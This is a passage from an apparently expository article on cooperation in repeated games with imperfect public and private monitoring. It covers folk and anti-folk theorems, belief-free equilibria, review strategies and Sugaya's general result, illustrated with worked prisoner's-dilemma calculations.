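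If a defection raises the chance of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.2, the signal is still useless for this kind of arrangement. The punishment for each bad signal would have to take away ten rounds' worth of a player's gains from cooperation. Bad signals arrive by chance once every ten rounds on average, even when everyone cooperates, so the punishments would cancel all of those gains.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more defections. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and a 0.4 chance of detecting a defection, the best payoff is 2/3. Raising the chance of detection to 0.9 lifts it to 0.88, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 instead lifts it to 0.97. If both probabilities fall by the same factor, as in the row with 0.01 and 0.04, the best payoff stays at 2/3. The players must then be much more patient, because most defections go unpunished and the rare punishments have to be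 severe.

### How theorists search for the best equilibrium

The formula assumes that both players always cooperate in good times and suffer equally in bad ones. More complicated strategies might do better, but there are too many to check one by one, since each can respond differently to every possible history of signals. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) solved this with a recursive method for analyzing payoffs instead of strategies. *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) builds on that method.

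The method covers equilibria in which players base their actions only on the public signals. After any history of such signals, the players face the same infinite game that they faced at the start. The payoffs they expect from then on must therefore be equilibrium payoffs of the original game. The method uses this fact in four steps:

1. Choose a set W of payoffs that might be possible in equilibrium, with one number for each player.
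2. Take one combination of payoffs from W. Look for actions today, and a continuation payoff from W for each signal, that together give the players exactly that combination.
3. Check that no player could gain by choosing a different action today, given how this would change the probabilities of the signals. If nobody could, the combination is *enforceable*.
4. Repeat this for everything in W. If every combination is enforceable with continuation payoffs from W itself, the set is *self-generating*, and all the payoffs in it are equilibrium payoffs.

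The last step works because the players can start from any combination in the set, take the actions that go with it and let the signal determine the next combination. That one is also in the set, so they can continue in the same way forever. No player gains by deviating once at any point, and in a discounted game with bounded payoffs this means that no player can gain by deviating more than once either.

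In the worked example with δ = 5/6, a set with only two members is enough: both players get 2/3, or both get 0. To support 0, the players defect and expect 0 whatever the signal is, so neither has a reason to cooperate. To support 2/3, they cooperate and expect 2/3 after a good signal and 0 after a bad one. Cooperating is then worth

1/6 · 1 + 5/6 · (0.9 · 2/3) = 2/3,

and defecting is worth

1/6 · 2 + 5/6 · (0.6 · 2/3) = 2/3.

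Defecting does not pay, and both payoffs are enforceable using only each other. The set is self-generating.

Theorists can also use the method to find the limits of cooperation. They start with a set large enough to contain every equilibrium payoff, remove the payoffs that are not enforceable, and repeat the test on what is left. Suppose that δ is 0.9, that both players always get the same payoff, and that the highest payoff in the starting set is 1. Even if the players could count on 1 after a good signal, the punishment after bad signals would limit today's value to 0.967. Payoffs above 0.967 are therefore removed, and with 0.967 as the highest possible continuation payoff, today's value is at most 0.937. Each repetition removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 2/3, so the upper limit converges to 2/3.

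### When the signal shows who is to blame

Now suppose that both players see two signals, one about each player. A player's signal is bad with probability 0.1 if it cooperated and 0.4 if it defected, and the errors are independent. The signals are no more accurate than before, but these probabilities now separate the two players:

| | Neither signal bad | Only A's signal bad | Only B's signal bad | Both bad |
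|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| **A defects** | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| **B defects** | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The players no longer need to punish each other at the same time. If only A's signal is bad, they can lower A's continuation payoff by x and raise B's by x. If only B's is bad, they do the opposite, and if both are bad, the transfers cancel. Defecting makes a player 30 percentage points more likely to make a transfer, so deterring it takes the same x as before, about 0.37 at δ = 0.9. But when both cooperate, each is as likely to receive a transfer as to make one, so false alarms shift value between them without lowering either one's average payoff.

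The players can do this without money by making transfers through later play. The player under suspicion cooperates in some rounds while its partner defects by agreement, which gives the suspect −1 and the partner 2, instead of 1 each. These transfers are wasteful, since the suspect loses 2 and its partner gains only 1. Patient players can avoid most of the waste by delaying small transfers, because many of them will cancel out when the next false alarm implicates the other player.

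In the recursive method, the players aim for payoffs slightly below those of full cooperation, say 0.95 each. This leaves room to raise one player's continuation payoff and lower the other's by the same amount. The required transfer shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ, so more patient players can aim closer to 1.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved a folk theorem based on this idea. It relies on identifiability, the condition that signals can tell one player's deviation from another's. In its full form the theorem makes three assumptions, which Fudenberg and Yamamoto also adopt:

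- Each action of a player must produce its own pattern of signals, which no mixture of the player's other actions could reproduce. Theorists call this individual full rank.
- For each pair of players, the changes that one can cause in the signals must be distinct from those that the other can cause. This is pairwise full rank.
- The game must allow the players' payoffs to vary separately, as in the folk theorem for perfect monitoring with three or more players.

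Sufficiently patient players can then come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above their reservation values. A version of the theorem with milder conditions needs fewer distinct signals, but covers only payoffs that are better for everyone than an equilibrium of the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, these payoffs still include those from near-full cooperation.

The signals can be very noisy, as long as deviations by different players affect them differently. The theorem applies when the signals' accuracy stays fixed as players become more patient. Other bounds apply when accuracy and patience vary together.

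The players also don't need a separate signal for each person. Suppose two partners see only how their joint project turns out. If both work, it is late with probability 0.1 and faulty with probability 0.1. If A slacks off, the chance of delay rises to 0.4, and if B slacks off, the chance of a fault rises to 0.4. The partners can agree that A compensates B for delays and B compensates A for faults. A partner who worked properly will often have to pay, but the payments cancel out on average.

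### Why a single good-or-bad signal is not enough

This solution does not work if the project can only succeed or fail, because a payment from one partner to the other after a failure weakens the recipient's reason to work. Failure must hurt both partners to give both a reason to work, so their combined payoff has to fall even when bad luck caused the failure.

It makes no difference if failure is stronger evidence against one partner than against the other. Suppose that slack work by A raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.4, while slack work by B raises it only to 0.3. Failure still has to hurt both partners, and B more than A, because B's slack work is harder to detect. With only two possible results, a partner can change only the chance of failure, so deviations by A and B can differ only in how much they change it. Pairwise full rank requires at least three different signals for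 two players with two actions each, and at least m + n − 1 for players with m and n actions.

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) proved that the loss can persist however patient the players are. In its game, the partners can choose among many actions but see only one of two outcomes. As long as the partners discount the future at all, every equilibrium falls short of full efficiency by at least a margin that does not shrink as they become more patient. The result covers strategies that treat the partners differently as well as those that punish them equally.

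The margin disappears if the partners do not discount at all and care only about their long-run average payoff. Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, shows that they can then achieve every efficient outcome that both prefer to the equilibrium of the stage game, even if they see only the joint result. This works, roughly, because a gain in any limited number of rounds does not affect a long-run average. Partners can therefore judge each other on longer and longer records, in which bad luck evens out and persistent shirking becomes visible. A partner with even a slight preference for earlier payoffs would shirk whenever the record left room to do so without punishment.

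Fudenberg and Maskin point out that two-player games with perfect monitoring have no such jump, so almost perfectly patient players can do about as well as players who do not discount. In a partnership whose members see only success or failure, by contrast, the result for perfectly patient players is a poor guide to what very patient players can achieve.

Players can sometimes avoid part of the problem by taking turns cooperating. If only one is supposed to cooperate in each round, a bad signal counts against that player alone. The other is supposed to defect, which it wants to do anyway, so the players can safely reward it after bad news. Taking turns gives each player an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 before any losses. If the probability of bad news is 0.1 when both cooperate and 0.2 when one defects, joint punishment leaves them with nothing. Very patient players who take turns can come close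 to 0.5, provided that a second defection raises the probability further, say to 0.3. If the first two probabilities are instead 0.1 and 0.4, joint punishment is better because it gives each player 2/3.

The railway cartel had more information than a single good-or-bad signal. Fink's car counts showed how much each railroad carried, so in principle a member with a suspiciously large share could have compensated the others. A price war hurts every member, including those that kept to the agreement. Some cartels have used both side payments of this kind and price wars.

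### When players do not know how accurate the signal is

All these results assume that the players know how likely each signal is after each combination of actions. Partners in a new venture may know that hard work makes success more likely but not how often the venture fails when everyone works hard. After a run of failures, they may also draw different conclusions, because each partner knows only their own effort.

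Fudenberg and Yamamoto avoid tracking these beliefs by looking for strategies that are in equilibrium whatever the true probabilities are. A player following such a strategy has no reason to deviate even if it learns the truth. They prove a folk theorem for this case too, under the additional condition that, roughly, the signals eventually reveal the true probabilities even if one player deviates from the agreement.

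The condition can fail if slack work in an easy venture produces the same results as hard work in a difficult one, because the partners then cannot tell which of the two occurred. In one of Fudenberg and Yamamoto's examples, near-full cooperation would be possible under each set of probabilities if the partners knew which set applied. When they don't know, the equilibria that work under every set fall short of full efficiency, even for very patient partners.

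## Why do ordinary punishments fail when signals are private?

In Green and Porter's model, firms join a price war even though they know weak demand set it off, because they all saw the same low price and each expects the others to join. A player with a private signal may also conclude that a bad signal was an accident, but it has no reason to expect its partner, who did not see the signal, to punish. If it punishes alone, it ends cooperation for little gain.

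### Grim trigger after one bad signal

Suppose again that two players have the standard payoffs, δ = 0.9 and 5 per cent errors. The errors are conditionally independent, so, given both players' actions, one player's signal does not help predict the other's. Grim trigger is an equilibrium only if a player wants to follow it when its partner does.

Both players cooperate in round one, and one of them then receives a bad signal. That player knows the signal is an error, because its partner is following grim trigger, which starts with cooperation. The partner read the player's own cooperation correctly with probability 0.95, so it will probably cooperate in round two, with a 5 per cent chance that it has started to defect forever.

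The player can ignore the signal and carry on as if it had been good, or it can start defecting. The value of each choice depends on what the partner has seen:

- If neither player has started to defect, each can expect an average payoff of 0.556.
- If only the partner has started, the player gets −1 now, and −1 again in each later round until it notices. This is worth V = 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.05 × V, or −0.105.
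- If only the player has started, it gets 2 until the partner notices, which is worth 0.209.
- If both have started, each gets 0.

Ignoring the signal is therefore worth about 0.52 (0.95 × 0.556 − 0.05 × 0.105), while punishing is worth about 0.20 (0.95 × 0.209).

The partner is in the same position, so it would ignore a bad first signal too. A player could then defect in round one and collect 2 instead of 1 without being punished, which means the threat of punishment does not deter defection.

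More accurate signals give the player even more reason to ignore a bad one. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, ignoring it is worth 0.98, while punishing is still worth 0.20. However rare errors are, the player considers an error more likely than a defection, because in this equilibrium a defection in round one has probability zero. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Topics in Repeated Games* that this creates a discontinuity, since grim trigger works when signals are perfect but not when they are independent and very slightly imperfect.

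Grim trigger also fails for less patient players. A player holds the same beliefs about its partner after a good first signal as after a bad one, but grim trigger requires it to cooperate after the good signal and defect after the bad one. Both actions can be optimal only if the player is indifferent between them, which with 5 per cent errors happens at a single discount factor, about 0.569. Even at that discount factor, the strategy fails one round later, because after two good signals the chance that the partner is still cooperating is 94.7 per cent instead of 95, and this small drop is enough to make defecting better.

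### Guessing what the partner has seen

A bad signal in a later round can be real evidence that the partner is defecting, because the partner may have misread the player earlier and begun to punish. The table shows what a player who has cooperated so far should believe if its partner follows grim trigger.

| Signals so far | Chance that partner cooperates next | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting forever |
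|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95% | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Good, bad | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Good, bad, bad | 4% | −0.08 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the partner is as likely to have defected in round two as to have cooperated, yet the player still does better by cooperating. Defecting becomes the better choice only after another bad signal.

These beliefs are correct only for a partner that punishes after one bad signal. If the partner also waits for a second one, the player should infer something different from a bad signal, and its best response changes. Each player has to estimate both what its partner has seen and what the partner believes the player has seen. After ten rounds, the partner could have received any of 1,024 sequences of good and bad signals. Compte and Postlewaite (2010), in *Plausible Cooperation*, observe that equilibria under private monitoring often seem unrealistically complex.

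The recursive method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti can't simplify the problem in the usual way, because it relies on both players knowing which continuation they have reached. With private signals, one player may have started punishing while the other is still cooperating, and those two continuation strategies need not form an equilibrium. Each only has to be optimal against the mixture of strategies the partner might be following, which depends on the player's own private history. Kandori wrote in 2001 that theorists understood public monitoring well but until recently had known little about private monitoring.

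### The anti-folk theorems

Matsushima extended the argument against grim trigger to a large class of strategies in *On the theory of repeated games with private information* (1991). Wolitzky gives a version of the theorem with these assumptions:

- The stage game has only one Nash equilibrium, and it does not involve randomising.
- Signals are conditionally independent, and every signal is possible after any actions.
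- Players do not randomise.
- Players disregard irrelevant information: if two private histories lead a player to the same beliefs about what the others have done and seen, it continues in the same way after both.

Under these assumptions, players repeat the equilibrium of the stage game in every round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means permanent defection. Since players do not randomise, each already knows what the others will do in round one, and its signal reveals nothing about what they saw. Each player therefore ignores its signal, so actions in round one have no effect on later play, and each player chooses whatever is best for that round alone. The same reasoning then applies to each later round in turn.

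The theorem does not cover every equilibrium, and its most disputable assumption is the one about irrelevant information. A player that is indifferent between cooperating and defecting loses nothing by basing its choice on an uninformative signal, so rationality alone does not rule out such behaviour. Most successful constructions for private monitoring rely on this indifference or on randomisation.

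Wolitzky gives a reason to doubt equilibria that rely on indifferent players responding to past signals. If players' tastes vary a little from round to round, an indifferent player should follow its current taste rather than an irrelevant past signal. Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, proves a general result of this kind. In communication games, players whose preferences are private to any realistic degree cannot base their strategies on private information that is irrelevant to their payoffs. Barton also applies the result to repeated games that combine public signals with conditionally independent private ones.

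Uncertainty about the discount factor creates another difficulty, since a player that is exactly indifferent at δ = 0.9 will generally not be indifferent at 0.91. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) look for strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. When signals are conditionally independent and every signal is always possible, permanent defection is the only such outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. Under perfect monitoring, cooperation can still meet this requirement.

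In *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, Compte (2002) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players receive imperfect private signals of each other's current actions. He considers only strategies in which a player never returns to cooperation once it has started defecting. If the players are patient enough, every equilibrium in such strategies gives them close to the payoff that each could guarantee itself, which is 0 in the standard game. The result covers both players that defect after one bad signal and players that wait for more evidence.

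Pęski (2012), in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that signals are independent. His theorem makes three assumptions:

- There are infinitely many possible signals, and they are connected, meaning that nobody can divide them into two groups that lead to clearly different beliefs about the other players.
- Each player's strategy has a finite past, so in any round it can continue in only finitely many ways.
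- Small random shocks, independent across players and rounds, affect how much each player likes each action.

In any equilibrium of this kind, players' behaviour does not depend on the past, and each round's play is an equilibrium of the stage game, whatever the discount factor. Suppose a firm judges its rival by sales figures with infinitely many possible values. A finite past forces the firm to sort these figures into a few groups, such as "acceptable" and "suspicious", so two figures that lead to almost identical beliefs will fall into different groups. To behave differently across those groups, the firm would have to treat the two figures differently, but the beliefs are so close that the shock to its payoffs should determine what it does instead. The firm must therefore behave the same way in both groups. Since the signals are connected, this reasoning extends to all the groups.

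Pęski shows that all three assumptions matter, because if any of them fails, some games have equilibria in which players respond to the past. Conditionally independent signals are typically not connected, since a player's own action can affect its beliefs whatever signal it receives. Pęski's theorem therefore complements Matsushima's.

Large groups face a further limit, even if their members solve these coordination problems. Pai, Roth and Ullman show in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that, at a fixed discount factor, players come close to an equilibrium of the stage game in every round if the signals change little enough when any one player acts differently.

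These theorems concern equilibria, so they do not predict that people will always defect. Subjects in the New York experiment often cooperated even though their signals were private and independent. But the theorems do rule out the simple explanation that each subject cooperated because a fully rational partner would have a strict reason to punish after a bad signal.

### Why shared errors help

The player in the grim trigger example ignored a bad signal because its partner had probably seen a good one. If errors tend to affect both players at once, a bad signal suggests that the partner saw one too. For instance, weak demand lowers the sales of every firm in a market, so a firm with poor sales can infer that its rival's sales were probably poor too, and that the rival may be about to start a price war.

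In the next table, both players cooperated in round one, and one of them has just seen a bad signal. The error rate stays at 5 per cent and δ at 0.9, but the chance that the partner has also received a false alarm varies.

| Chance that partner also saw a false alarm | Value of ignoring the signal | Value of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
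| 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 90% | −0.03 | 0.02 |

When the partner also sees nine out of ten of a player's false alarms, the player does better by punishing after an alarm, even though it knows that its partner cooperated. If the signals were independent, it would not punish even if they were fifty times as accurate. The player needs to know what its partner saw so that they can punish at the same time, and more accurate signals only help it learn what the partner did.

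### When signals are almost public

Mailath and Morris (2002), in *Repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, found that grim trigger often stops being an equilibrium when players receive slightly different versions of a public signal, however small the differences. But equilibria in which players look back only over a limited stretch of history survive.

Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, give a more general definition of "almost public". Each player has a rule that translates its private signals into values of a public signal. Monitoring is within ε of public if, whatever the players do, two conditions hold:

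- The probability that all players' signals translate into a given public value is within ε of that value's probability under public monitoring.
- A player whose own signal translates into that value is at least 1 − ε sure that everyone else's does too.

A simple rule shows why a short memory helps. Suppose two players cooperate in the first round, then cooperate if the last signal was good and defect if it was bad. The signal is public, and is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.2 otherwise. At δ = 0.9, defecting after a good signal raises a player's average payoff by 0.10 today but lowers it by 0.17 by making a bad signal more likely next time. After a bad signal, cooperating would only lower the player's average payoff by 0.10, because the partner will defect and the next signal will be good with probability 0.2 either way.

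If each player instead sees its own copy of the signal, and the copies occasionally differ, a player that sees a bad copy is still almost sure that its partner has seen one too. The margins are wide enough that a little doubt does not change its choice. When the copies differ, the players act differently for a round, but they act together again as soon as their copies match.

Grim trigger cannot repair such a mistake. Suppose that the signal is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.3 if one defects and 0.1 if both do, and that the players' copies of it differ 1 per cent of the time. A player that sees a bad copy in round one begins to defect, 99 per cent sure that its partner will too. If it then sees four good copies in a row, the chance that its partner is still cooperating rises to about 44 per cent, because good signals are three times as likely with one defector as with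 two. Returning to cooperation is now worth about 0.15, against 0.12 for defecting forever, so the player would abandon the punishment. If the copies differ less often, it takes a longer run of good signals to create the same doubt, but the strategy still fails.

Mailath and Morris (2006) studied strict equilibria, in which players strictly prefer the actions they are supposed to take. They proved that if such an equilibrium has bounded recall, meaning that behaviour depends only on the last L signals, it remains an equilibrium whenever private signals are close enough to public ones. They also proved that strict equilibria that need only finitely many states but let early signals affect behaviour indefinitely fail if private signals are rich enough, that is, if they vary enough in what they reveal about the other players' histories.

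Green and Porter's price-war strategies do not have bounded recall, even though each war is short. Firms ignore the price during a war, so if it has been low for the last L periods, a firm cannot tell from those periods alone whether a war has just begun or is about to end. Two firms that disagreed about when the first war started could keep starting and ending wars at different times for as long as prices remained low.

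Requiring bounded recall may itself reduce cooperation. Mailath and Morris cite a 2005 result by Cole and Kocherlakota that, in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the set of equilibrium payoffs collapses when players must use symmetric strategies with bounded recall. The prospects for cooperation are better when private signals are both almost perfect and almost public. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall* provides results that theorists can use to prove a folk theorem for this case.

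Players also need to agree after rare signals. Pęski notes that with infinitely many signals, monitoring can be very close to public overall but still produce rare signals that carry no information about what others saw, or that suggest the others misread the public signal. Such signals can link "good" to "bad" through a series of small changes in belief. If strategies also depend only on a finite past and payoffs are subject to small shocks, his theorem rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the players' signals almost always agree.

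## Can cooperation be rebuilt under private monitoring?

Game theorists have found cooperative equilibria under private monitoring by dropping the anti-folk theorems' restrictions on strategies. In some of these equilibria, players randomise at the start so that bad signals become believable as evidence of defection. In others, each player keeps its partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting, or judges its partner over long blocks of rounds instead of single rounds.

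### Making bad news believable

A player following grim trigger ignores a bad signal in round one because it knows that its partner cooperated. Sekiguchi addressed this problem in 1997, and Bhaskar and Obara extended his solution in 2002. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, describes their construction, in which each player starts by secretly choosing at random between grim trigger and permanent defection. Because some players then defect in round one, a bad signal is evidence that the partner defected.

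Players are willing to randomise only if both plans give them the same payoff. With the standard payoffs, δ = 0.9 and independent errors of 5 per cent, each player would have to choose permanent defection with 77 per cent probability, which leaves an average payoff of only 0.05. Even then, the threat of punishment would fail later, because after two good signals a player would again do better to ignore a bad one.

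Both problems arise because patient players value continued cooperation highly. Bhaskar and Obara therefore split the rounds into separate games. With five games, rounds 1, 6, 11 and so on form one game, rounds 2, 7, 12 and so on form another, and players in each game ignore signals from the others. Players wait five rounds between moves in the same game, so a discount factor of 0.9 per round becomes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, within each game.

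At that discount factor, a player is indifferent between the two plans if its partner chooses grim trigger 88 per cent of the time. A bad signal in the first round then raises the chance that the partner chose permanent defection from 12 to 72 per cent, so the player does better to defect. The player also does better to defect when a bad signal follows any number of good ones. The average payoff rises to 0.74, and for patient players it can get arbitrarily close to 1 if errors are rare enough.

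Players in this equilibrium still have to estimate what their partners have seen.

### Making the partner indifferent

In a belief-free equilibrium, players don't need to estimate what the others have privately seen, because each player's strategy is optimal whatever that was. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) develop a general theory of these equilibria in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, and credit the first examples to Piccione and to Ely and Välimäki. Ely and Välimäki (1999) proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma when private signals are accurate enough. Their strategies need only a finite number of states and some randomisation.

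Two states are enough for a worked example. Each player is either cooperating or defecting, and changes state by these rules:

- A cooperating player that gets a bad signal switches to defection with probability s. After a good signal it keeps cooperating.
- A defecting player that gets a good signal returns to cooperation with the same probability s. After a bad signal it keeps defecting.

Let V₁ be the partner's average payoff when the player is cooperating, V₀ its average payoff when the player is defecting, and ε the error rate. Against a cooperating player, the partner's two choices are worth

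cooperate: (1 − δ) · 1 + δ(V₁ − εs(V₁ − V₀))

defect: (1 − δ) · 2 + δ(V₁ − (1 − ε)s(V₁ − V₀)).

The two are equal if

1 − δ = δ(1 − 2ε)s(V₁ − V₀).

Against a defecting player, cooperation also costs the partner 1 today. It makes the player's return to cooperation more likely by (1 − 2ε)s, so the same equation makes the partner indifferent in this case too. Solving for the three unknowns gives

V₁ = 1 − ε/(1 − 2ε), V₀ = ε/(1 − 2ε), s = (1 − δ)/(δ(1 − 4ε)).

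With 5 per cent errors and δ = 0.9, s is about 0.14 and mutual cooperation is worth 1 − 0.05/0.9, or about 0.94. The next table checks the indifference:

| Player's state | Partner's choice | Payoff today, times 0.1 | Chance that player cooperates next round | Continuation payoff, times 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | Cooperate | 0.100 | 99.3% | 0.844 | 0.944 |
| Cooperating | Defect | 0.200 | 86.8% | 0.744 | 0.944 |
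| Defecting | Cooperate | −0.100 | 13.2% | 0.156 | 0.056 |
| Defecting | Defect | 0 | 0.7% | 0.056 | 0.056 |

Only the player's state affects what the partner can earn. The partner cannot improve on these totals, even if it learns which state the player is in, so every strategy is a best response, including the two-state strategy itself. This is how the equilibrium avoids the failure of grim trigger. After a bad signal in round one, a player knows that its partner cooperated, but switching to defection does not lower its own payoff, so it is willing to switch about one time in seven. Matsushima's 1991 theorem excludes this kind of response to an irrelevant signal.

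With a 5 per cent error rate, the strategy works for any δ above 0.56. Below that, it fails because s would have to be greater than 1. At the threshold, s equals 1 and the strategy is tit-for-tat. If players misread each other a quarter of the time or more, the strategy fails however patient they are.

The loss of ε/(1 − 2ε) has the same form as the loss from joint punishment under a public signal, pg/(q − p), and patience reduces neither. The figure of 0.94 depends on discounting. Both players start by cooperating, but false alarms accumulate, and the chance that a given player is cooperating falls to 75 per cent after 50 rounds and eventually approaches one half. More patient players switch less often, so this decline is slower and their average payoff stays the same.

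A rule that remembers only the last signal avoids the decline. *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Olszewski, 2007) adds 1 to each of the standard payoffs, which leaves the incentives unchanged. The players follow generous tit-for-tat, forgiving as often as they can while still deterring defection. In the worked example, each player's average payoff is again 0.94 if both start by cooperating, but cooperation settles at 93 per cent.

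Belief-free equilibria also allow unequal outcomes. In Olszewski's second construction, one player can earn close to 1.5 while the other earns close to 0, because the favoured player may defect without consequences in almost half of all rounds. The favoured player always defects in these free rounds, so its actions there cannot punish or reward its partner. If exactly half the rounds were free, the remaining rounds could not provide enough incentive, because after two bad signals the favoured player would have to defect with a probability greater than 1. If m of every 2m + 1 rounds are free, the remaining rounds can provide enough incentive, as long as players are patient enough and signals are accurate enough.

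The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable to belief-free equilibria. Ely and colleagues find that in most other games these equilibria fall short of a folk theorem, even when noise vanishes. Olszewski derives a bound that helps to explain why. Every action a player might take, including those it uses to punish, must be equally good for it. Its payoff in a given round therefore cannot exceed what the least rewarding of these actions earns against the partner's most favourable choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the less rewarding action, but it still earns the full 1 when the partner cooperates.

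### Judging long blocks of play

Round-by-round punishment reduces payoffs more when signals are poor. If players misread each other 20 per cent of the time, mutual cooperation in the two-state equilibrium is worth only 0.67. But many poor signals together can be reliable. In *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Matsushima (2004) proved a folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma that sets no condition on the signals' accuracy, as long as they are conditionally independent.

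His players use review strategies, which divide the game into long blocks. Each player takes the same action throughout a block, then counts the bad signals it received and decides whether to cooperate or defect in the next block.

Suppose that blocks last 30 rounds and errors occur 20 per cent of the time. A player then expects 6 bad signals if its partner cooperates throughout and 24 if it defects throughout. Let a cooperating player fail its partner if it counts ten or more. After a failed review it switches to defection with a probability that makes failure cost the partner about 32, where a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1. Leaving aside discounting within the block, the partner faces these choices:

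| Rounds in which partner defects | Gain from defecting | Chance of failing the review | Added expected cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 40% | 10.8 |
| 30 | 30 | almost 100% | 30 |

The partner does equally well by cooperating or defecting for the whole block, and worse by cooperating in only some rounds. A similar rule lets a defecting player return to cooperation if it counts fewer than ten bad signals. At the start of each block, both actions are therefore optimal for a player whatever its partner has seen, as in a belief-free equilibrium.

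A partner that cooperates throughout fails 6 per cent of its reviews, which reduces its average payoff to 0.93. Longer blocks reduce the loss further, but they also require more patience:

| Rule, with 20 per cent errors | Value of mutual cooperation | Lowest δ, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to each signal | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Blocks of 30 rounds, fail at 10 bad signals | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Blocks of 300 rounds, fail at 75 bad signals | 0.98 | 0.998 |

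Conditional independence matters because it keeps a player from learning during the block how its review is going. If its own signals suggested that it had already failed, it would defect for the rest of the block. Matsushima also considers games where signals are correlated only through a common shock nobody observes, such as weak demand. He finds that efficient outcomes are still possible for almost all such signal structures if players can receive enough different signals.

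### A folk theorem for private monitoring

Most private signals are neither independent nor almost perfect. Kandori called the general case one of the best-known open questions in economic theory. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, settled it for two players by showing that the folk theorem holds generically if each player has enough possible signals. The players don't need a separate communication channel or a public random event.

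"Generically" means that the result holds for almost all signal structures. The exceptions are cases in which the signal probabilities satisfy some exact relationship, and a small change in those probabilities would restore the result. The signals can be inaccurate, and they can be correlated in almost any way.

In a 2011 working paper of the same title, Sugaya claims the result for any number of players. It assumes full dimensionality, and it is enough for each player to have at least twice as many possible signals as the total number of actions across all players. That means eight signals in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, although the proof needs only six. Private signals that are only good or bad, as in the worked examples above, do not meet this condition, so showing that cooperation is possible with them relies on the narrower theorems for accurate or conditionally independent monitoring.

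The general result is less secure for three or more players. The journal article covers only two, and the general version does not seem to have been published in a journal. Another version of Sugaya's working paper also covers any number of players, but it defines the payoffs that players can guarantee themselves using pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomisation. Sugaya also cites results for particular cases with larger groups. Hörner and Olszewski are credited with folk theorems for almost perfect monitoring in 2006 and almost public monitoring in 2009, and Yamamoto with extending Matsushima's result to a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players.

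Sugaya's proof combines the earlier ideas. Play consists of long phases, and each player has a generous and a harsh strategy for a phase. Both are optimal at the start of each phase, whatever the others have seen, so players can choose between them to reward or punish past conduct. Each phase then has three parts:

1. The players tell one another which strategy they have chosen.
2. They play the game for many rounds and collect signals.
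3. They report what they saw during the phase.

They do this through their actions in the game. A player can send a message by repeating an action until its partner's noisy signals almost certainly reveal it. Misunderstandings remain possible, and players can no longer ignore what others may have seen once a phase is under way. The proof first assumes an idealised, slightly noisy channel. Its errors are arranged so that when a player discovers it has misread a message, it can be almost sure that the player controlling its future payoff has noticed the error too. Sugaya then replaces that channel with messages sent through actions.

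### When indifference has to be exact

These theorems prove that cooperative equilibria exist, but not that real players could keep to them. In the two-state example, a player must switch with probability 0.139, which is correct only if its partner's discount factor is 0.9.

If the partner's true discount factor is 0.89, then against a cooperating player it earns 0.99 from permanent defection and 0.95 from permanent cooperation, so it defects. If its discount factor is 0.91, it earns 0.89 from permanent defection and 0.94 from permanent cooperation, so it cooperates, but it also has a strict incentive never to punish. Once the player realises this, it can defect without risk.

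Cavounidis and colleagues found that when signals are conditionally independent, only permanent defection survives uncertainty about the discount factor. They argue that players often do not know the exact discount factor, because it may depend on future interest rates and because a firm or government may contain people with different degrees of patience.

In a hawk–dove game, where each player wants to be aggressive only if the other yields, Cavounidis and colleagues construct an equilibrium that uses private, independent signals to deter aggression and works at every sufficiently high discount factor. But the construction relies on a mixed equilibrium of the stage game, which the prisoner's dilemma lacks. They also describe conditional independence as a special case and leave open how much mixed strategies matter under private monitoring in general. Sugaya's theorem covers almost all correlated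 signals, but it fixes the discount factor before constructing the equilibrium, so it does not answer that question.

Small, private changes in players' tastes from round to round raise a related difficulty, because they give an otherwise indifferent player a reason to prefer one action. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2008) adds such shocks to a game with perfect monitoring and studies the one-round-memory strategies of Ely and Välimäki. For almost all distributions of the shocks, no equilibrium with one-round memory comes close to these strategies as the shocks become small. With unlimited memory, however, shocks can reproduce any equilibrium in which players always give every action some probability. The shocks are therefore a serious problem for the one-round-memory strategies but do not rule out the payoffs those strategies achieve.

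### Defectors among cooperators

Heller asks what would happen in a large population whose members meet in pairs, if more successful strategies gradually spread. With the two-state strategy from the worked example, each member's average payoff depends on whom it meets:

| | Against the two-state strategy | Against permanent defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-state strategy** | 0.94 | −0.47 |
| **Permanent defection** | 0.94 | 0 |

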